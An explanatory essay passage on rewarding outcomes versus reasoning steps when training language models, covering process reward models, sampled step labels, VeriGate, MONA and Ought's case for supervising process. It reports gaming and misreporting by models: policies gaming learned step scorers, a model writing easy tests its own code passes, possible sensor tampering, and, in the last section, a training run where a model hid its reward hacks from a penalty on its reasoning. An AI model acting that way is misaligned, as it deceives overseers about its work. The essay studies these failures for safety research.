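information about the steps ≥ U − E − S

Here U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the judge starts thinking, E is the uncertainty due to its wrong verdicts, and S is the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge knew which steps were valid. Suppose that half of the solutions are correct and the judge can't tell which at first glance, so U is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, E is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the validity of the steps almost settles whether the answer is right, so S might be 0.1 bits, which leaves at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If S were 0.5 bits, the minimum would be only 0.03 bits.

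Errors are harder to locate when agents search for information or use software tools. An agent can fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored in an unproductive direction, even though none of its steps was clearly wrong. Knowing the verdict then helps little in finding the problem. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains on these tasks. Three judges' average accuracy in locating the first error rose by 2.5, 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points, from starting points between 41.5% and 43.7%. One judge gained 17.2 points on one set of tasks but lost 3.2 on another.

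Models trained to judge solutions can learn shortcuts too. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. It seems to have learned to tell that a solution was wrong without finding the error. A version of the same model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both tasks.

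### When the reasoning matters to a patient

A correct diagnosis reached for a bad reason can be dangerous because the next patient may differ in a detail the model ignored. Suppose a model learns to diagnose a heart attack whenever someone over 50 has chest pain. If most such patients in its training data had heart attacks, it will often be right. But some people with the same pain have a torn aorta, and the blood thinners used to treat a heart attack could kill them.

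The training of medical models often makes it easy to reward flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that the model could learn to choose the right letter through illogical reasoning.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether language models' medical reasoning responds to the facts of a case. They changed details in exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and chose the same drug. On average across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

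Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. But the model left the change out of its reasoning, which is worrying because a doctor who relied on that reasoning would think the model had considered the patient's actual condition. Deliberately corrupting the reasoning also had almost no effect on accuracy. When an edit changed the answer, the clinicians judged between 17.3% and 33.3% of the new answers harmful.

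This doesn't show that rewards for correct answers caused the problem, because most of these models were trained mainly by other methods. The two models tuned for reasoning also differed widely, as one ignored 80% of the changes and the other 51%.

*MamaReason* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, testing a clinical model on 217 pairs of cases, each with an original and an altered version. After reinforcement learning, the model diagnosed both versions correctly in 138 pairs, six more than before. In another 42 pairs, it diagnosed only the original correctly, so it misdiagnosed the altered version in 23.3% of the pairs where it got the original right.

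## Does rewarding the process solve the problem?

Rewarding the process solves the problem only when the score for a step doesn't depend on how the run ended. Many step scores are estimates of whether the final answer will be right, so they reward mistakes that later steps repair. Scores from people or judge models avoid this, but a model can learn to earn high scores from them without reasoning any better.

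### Where step scores come from

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To train one, developers need a large set of steps labeled as sound or flawed, and the obvious way to get these labels is to ask people. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the annotators of PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped at the first error in each solution. Their labels are expensive and don't cover anything after that error. A judge model can label the steps for much less money, but it adds its own errors.

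Developers can use sampled continuations to label a step without anyone reading it. They cut a solution off after the step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many endings reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 500,000 questions, with six to eight solutions per question and eight continuations per step. They tried both soft labels, which give the share of continuations that succeed, and hard labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

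Suppose a step contains a mistake, and six of the eight continuations recover from it. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is "correct", although anyone reading the step would see the mistake. Using eight continuations instead of one reduces the effect of luck, but outcome bias remains because the continuations repair the mistake, just as the checker repaired the writer's flawed drafts, and the flawed step gets the credit.

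Hard labels are especially lenient. If continuations recover from a flawed step 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

so the flawed step will almost always count as correct. They can be too harsh as well. On a difficult problem that the model finishes correctly only 10% of the time after a sound step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the sound step counts as wrong. With 32 continuations, this second error falls to about 3%, but the flawed step now passes practically every time.

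Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on each kind of label. The error-finding score in the table comes from ProcessBench and combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The last column shows how often the reward model picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Picking from eight solutions |
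|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even with the fewest examples. Sampled labels were weaker mainly on hard problems. On grade-school arithmetic, the new sampled labels scored 74.0 and the human labels 68.2, but on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the sampled labels scored 19.8 and the human labels 44.3.

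The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the reward models. That test also counts a right answer with flawed reasoning as a success, so it can favor a reward model that overlooks the flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that many existing process reward models gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that they had partly shifted from checking the steps to checking the answer.

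As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the sampled labels and a judge model agreed on where the error was. A reward model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also concludes that such filtering can make sampled labels more reliable, though they remain "anchored to the final target".

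### Scoring the change in the odds

A trainer can improve sampled labels by scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success, which is called the step's advantage. If 90% of continuations succeed before the flawed step and 75% after it, the step gets −0.15 instead of +0.75. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. This means that a policy that maximizes them also maximizes the original reward, which isn't guaranteed if it maximizes raw chances of success instead.

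Rewarding each step by the raw chance of success encourages padding. Suppose one solution has four steps, with a 0.9 chance of success after each, and another has ten steps, with a 0.75 chance after each. The chances add up to 3.6 for the first and 7.5 for the second, so training would favor the longer, worse solution. Rewarding the change in that chance at each step avoids the problem. When the changes are added up, the values in the middle cancel, as in Pan and Schölkopf's split of a return into skill and luck. This leaves the final result minus the chance of success before the first step. That starting chance depends only on the question, so padding can't raise the total.

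This method still gives a solution that makes a mistake and then repairs it the same total score as one that is sound throughout, because both end in the right answer. It does show the trainer which steps helped and which hurt, and that is valuable in a long solution. But if a model has memorized the answer and writes nonsense before stating it, the nonsense scores about zero because it doesn't change the chance of success. Catching this requires a judge that reads the reasoning.

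### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome-based and process-based supervision on grade-school word problems. Outcome-based supervision produced about as many correct answers with fewer labels, but sound reasoning required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best results reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

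*Let's Verify Step by Step* used competition problems and found a clearer advantage for process-based supervision. In its largest test, a reward model trained on human step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. But the two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the study also included a smaller, controlled comparison.

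Human labels were too expensive for that, so a large process reward model stood in for the annotators. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and new reward models learned from the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- the large model's verdict on each step
- the large model's verdict on the whole solution
- a check of the final answer

Each reward model then picked the best of 500 solutions. Those trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data, and those trained on whole-solution verdicts clearly beat those trained on answer checks. Process-based supervision seems to have two benefits. The large model's verdict on a whole solution can reject a right answer with bad reasoning, which explains why training on it worked better than training on answer checks. Its verdicts on single steps also show the reward model where the mistake is. *Let's Verify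 Step by Step* warns that its set of problems probably exaggerates the first benefit, because right answers with bad reasoning are unusually common there.

### Training a small model on its steps

Training is a harder test of a reward model than choosing among finished solutions, because during training the policy can adapt to the reward model's weaknesses. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward during training, using GRPO on grade-school problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

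| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |

Rewarding steps instead of answers raised the share of correct answers by ten percentage points, but the reasoning was valid less often, in about 10 of the 45 solutions (22%) compared with 18. The paper's abstract instead claims that step rewards led to more valid steps. Forty-five questions are too few to be sure which reward gives sounder reasoning, but the gap between 22% and 60% is harder to attribute to chance. The steps-only model wrote long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory solutions. Each line could match a reference calculation even if the lines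 didn't form a coherent solution.

A small weight on the final answer seems to have discouraged this rambling. The opposite mixture, with only 10% of the weight on steps, did worse than either pure reward. Palandye and colleagues think this was because its signals conflicted, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it. The comparison favors process rewards in one respect. The reference solutions contain every intermediate calculation, so the step reward gave the model far more information per question than the answer check did.

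### When the policy learns to please the step scorer

A learned process reward model is easier to game than a list of reference calculations. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used Zhang and colleagues' process reward model to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. When they used the product of its step scores as the only reward, the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school problems was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% when the reward came from final answers.

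VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' own method, uses the step scores only as a fallback. If some attempts at a question succeed and others fail, it applies ordinary GRPO to the final answers. If they all fail, the final answers provide no difference in reward to learn from, so VeriGate uses the step scores instead. It gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, subtracts the average for the group, and divides by the standard deviation. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

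The fallback rule mattered more than the formula, as the smaller model's average accuracy on six tests shows.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Sum of later step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Sum of later step scores, only when every attempt fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

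Both ways of using step scores did worse than checking final answers alone when they replaced that check, and better when they only filled its gaps. VeriGate's gain was 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Agrawal and colleagues report these as improvements of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative gains on each test. For the larger model, one more correct answer on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 counts as a 50% gain. The larger model lost only about a point when the product was its sole reward, so the collapse may mainly affect weak models, or may need longer training to appear in strong ones.

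Agrawal and colleagues detected the gaming with a second reward model. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on the product received an average score of 0.51 from the reward model used in its training but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, which was not used in its training. The model trained with VeriGate received 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, so the evidence here that VeriGate improves reasoning depends on Math-Shepherd's scores, and Math-Shepherd was itself trained using sampled continuations.

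VeriGate partly protects against gaming because it compares attempts with one another. If a new habit raises every step score in the group by the same amount, subtracting the average cancels the gain. But a habit usually starts in a few attempts, and those would still gain relative to the rest. Adding up later scores also gives more credit to the early steps of a long solution than to those of a short one, which could encourage padding.

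### Keeping the mistake and its repair apart

The sampled label of 0.75 mixes two facts, that a step is wrong and that later steps often fix it. Gan and colleagues built a reward model that keeps them apart. For each step, it estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then, and a repair probability β, the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. The probability g that the reasoning is valid after a step is

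new g = g × (1 − α) + (1 − g) × β

Suppose g is 0.95 and the next step contains an obvious mistake, with α = 0.9 and β = 0. Then g falls to 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10, and the mistake gets a low score. If the following step corrects the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, g rises to about 0.81, so the correction gets a high score.

This design can learn from both kinds of label. Step labels train g at each step, while an outcome label trains only the last g, which depends on all the earlier breaks and repairs. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labeled solutions for every step-labeled one. On average, their reward model beat Zhang and colleagues' by 5.6% when it guided a search through partial solutions and by 2.1% when it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. They built theirs on a newer language model, which may account for some of the gain.

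Outcome labels can still mislead it. If a solution reaches the right answer by coincidence, the label raises the repair probabilities of steps that repaired nothing. Gan and colleagues reduced this risk by using outcome labels that a judge model had already filtered, so their labels also depended on a model reading the solutions.

### Can results teach as much as step labels?

In theory, a learner can often recover the missing step rewards from final results. In the main theorem of Jia and colleagues, the learner has a set of recorded runs and knows only the total reward of each. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every action in every situation, so that the rewards in each run add up as closely as possible to the known total. It can then train a policy as if it had been given those step rewards. For a new policy, the error in estimating its total reward is at most about

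H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K / δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded runs, K the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often that happens in the recorded runs.

The data need to cover only single actions, not whole runs. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two options each, the recorded policy chose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation is only the step number, each action the new policy takes is twice as common under the new policy as in the data, so C is 2. The complete run is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common.

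The theorem assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is not too large. The last assumption is a problem for language models. If the situation includes everything the model has written so far, the final situation and action make up the whole run, so C in the example is a million after all. Outcome data are then as weak as people feared, unless a shorter description of the situation is enough to determine the reward.

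Learning from outcomes can be "not much harder" in this sense and still require much more data. In the formula, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps could require eight times as much data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap of n / ln n for a chain of n steps, which means outcome-based supervision needs about 6.7 times as many examples as process supervision with 20 steps and 21.7 times as many with 100. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows a factor of that size.

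For flawed reasoning, the more important limit is that the step rewards are recovered only from whether the final answer was right. If the total reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the learner finds the step rewards that best account for those totals. Even with unlimited data, it would give full credit to a shortcut that always led to the right answer.

### Judging the plan before the result

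Safety researchers have a different reason to prefer process-based supervision, which the research organization Ought explained in a 2022 post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it unfolded in space because they understood the plan and the parts. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way, by breaking long tasks into short pieces that people can understand and check.

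One of its examples is a program that advises a business. An outcome-based version would learn from investment returns and come to favor decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based version would imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, so it would get no extra credit for a lucky investment. The supervisor could use AI tools to evaluate the decisions thoroughly.

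Ought gives two main arguments for rewarding the process. First, some results arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy thirty years from now, so judging the reasoning is the only option. Second, when results are available, a capable system will eventually find ways to make them look good without being good, for example by tampering with the sensors that measure them. A system gains nothing from such tampering if it is never trained on the measurements.

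MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this idea into a training rule. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2025. Instead of crediting an action with the whole return, MONA keeps the immediate reward and replaces the later ones with an overseer's forecast, which the overseer makes without waiting to see what happens:

credit = reward now + the overseer's forecast of the action's later value

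The agent is myopic because later results don't affect the reward for its earlier actions, but the overseer can look as far ahead as they like. In one of the DeepMind experiments, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its own code would pass. Under MONA, the test-writing step got no credit when the code passed.

The rule also deals with other people's mistakes. An overseer who notices an undefended queen can forecast −1 for the move, which keeps that credit even if the opponent never takes the queen. A flawed draft gets a low forecast whether or not the checker repairs it. But the overseer has to forecast what the designer cares about. An overseer who accurately predicted the billing program's income, including the double payments, would still approve of confusing invoices.

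### What the overseer fails to recognize

Rewarding a program according to an overseer's forecasts instead of results swaps the errors in results for the overseer's errors. Suppose an unfamiliar move wins 70% of games and the usual one 60%, but the overseer thinks the unfamiliar move wins only 50%. A program that learns from results would probably find the better move after a few hundred games with each. A program that learns from the forecasts will avoid it, and more games won't help, because the overseer makes the same mistake every time.

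Existing step scorers make this kind of mistake. Palandye and colleagues' reward gives no credit for a valid calculation that isn't in the reference solution. Agrawal and colleagues found that on a difficult set of problems, their process reward model gave low scores to many solutions with correct answers. Some of those solutions may have deserved low scores for bad reasoning, but a reward model that is well calibrated only on easy problems will be less reliable on hard ones, where new methods would be most useful.

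Overseers can correct their forecasts by looking at results from many games. If they learn that the unfamiliar move won 700 of 1,000 games against varied opponents, they should raise their forecast for it. The results then serve as evidence of the move's ex ante value, and the program isn't rewarded for any single lucky win. But training discourages the program from trying the move often enough to produce that evidence, so somebody has to schedule the trials.

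MONA removes the incentive for plans that succeed several steps later in ways the overseer didn't foresee, but an agent can still game the forecast itself by learning to write a single step that looks better than it is. The product of step scores in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment failed this way, without any long-term plan.

Ought concedes that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any one metric. In image recognition and language processing, systems that learned from final results replaced ones that people had divided into meaningful parts. This history gives reason to expect that process-based training will lose some performance and that companies will drift back to outcome-based training. In experiments, the effect of step rewards varied. They improved the result by ten points for Palandye and colleagues' small model, whose steps a program could check against a reference,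 and worsened it by about fifteen points for Agrawal and colleagues' smaller model when a learned scorer supplied the entire reward. Ought also suggests a compromise for the business adviser, in which the supervisor's foresight determines which actions are acceptable and predicted long-term results decide only between those that look about equally good.

### Punishing the admission

Rewarding good steps is different from penalizing what a model writes about its bad steps. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

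During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but hacking did not decline. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

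Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model in that run kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its hacks, but weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, because the quoted passage doesn't include the change in hacking for the comparison run.

A calculation shows why a model would learn this. Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by 0.3 and the grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions one.

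| Behavior | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Takes no shortcut | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | −0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | +0.3 |

With the penalty, a model scores lower for taking the shortcut and admitting it than for avoiding the shortcut, but it scores highest for taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. A larger penalty wouldn't change that. For avoiding the shortcut (the first row) to score highest, the grader would have to find shortcuts in the solution itself and penalize them whether or not the model admits to them. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

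Process-based supervision can make the same error because, in mathematics, the steps a trainer wants to score are often the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes "I'll assume the triangle is equilateral" and loses points for an unproved assumption. The model could learn to prove the claim or to state it as if it had been proved. If the scorer can check the claim independently, as a program can check a calculation or the result of a tool call, rewording the claim won't raise the score. If the scorer has only the model's account of what it did, hiding the assumption may be the easiest way to a higher score, and the trainer loses the sentence that would have revealed the problem.
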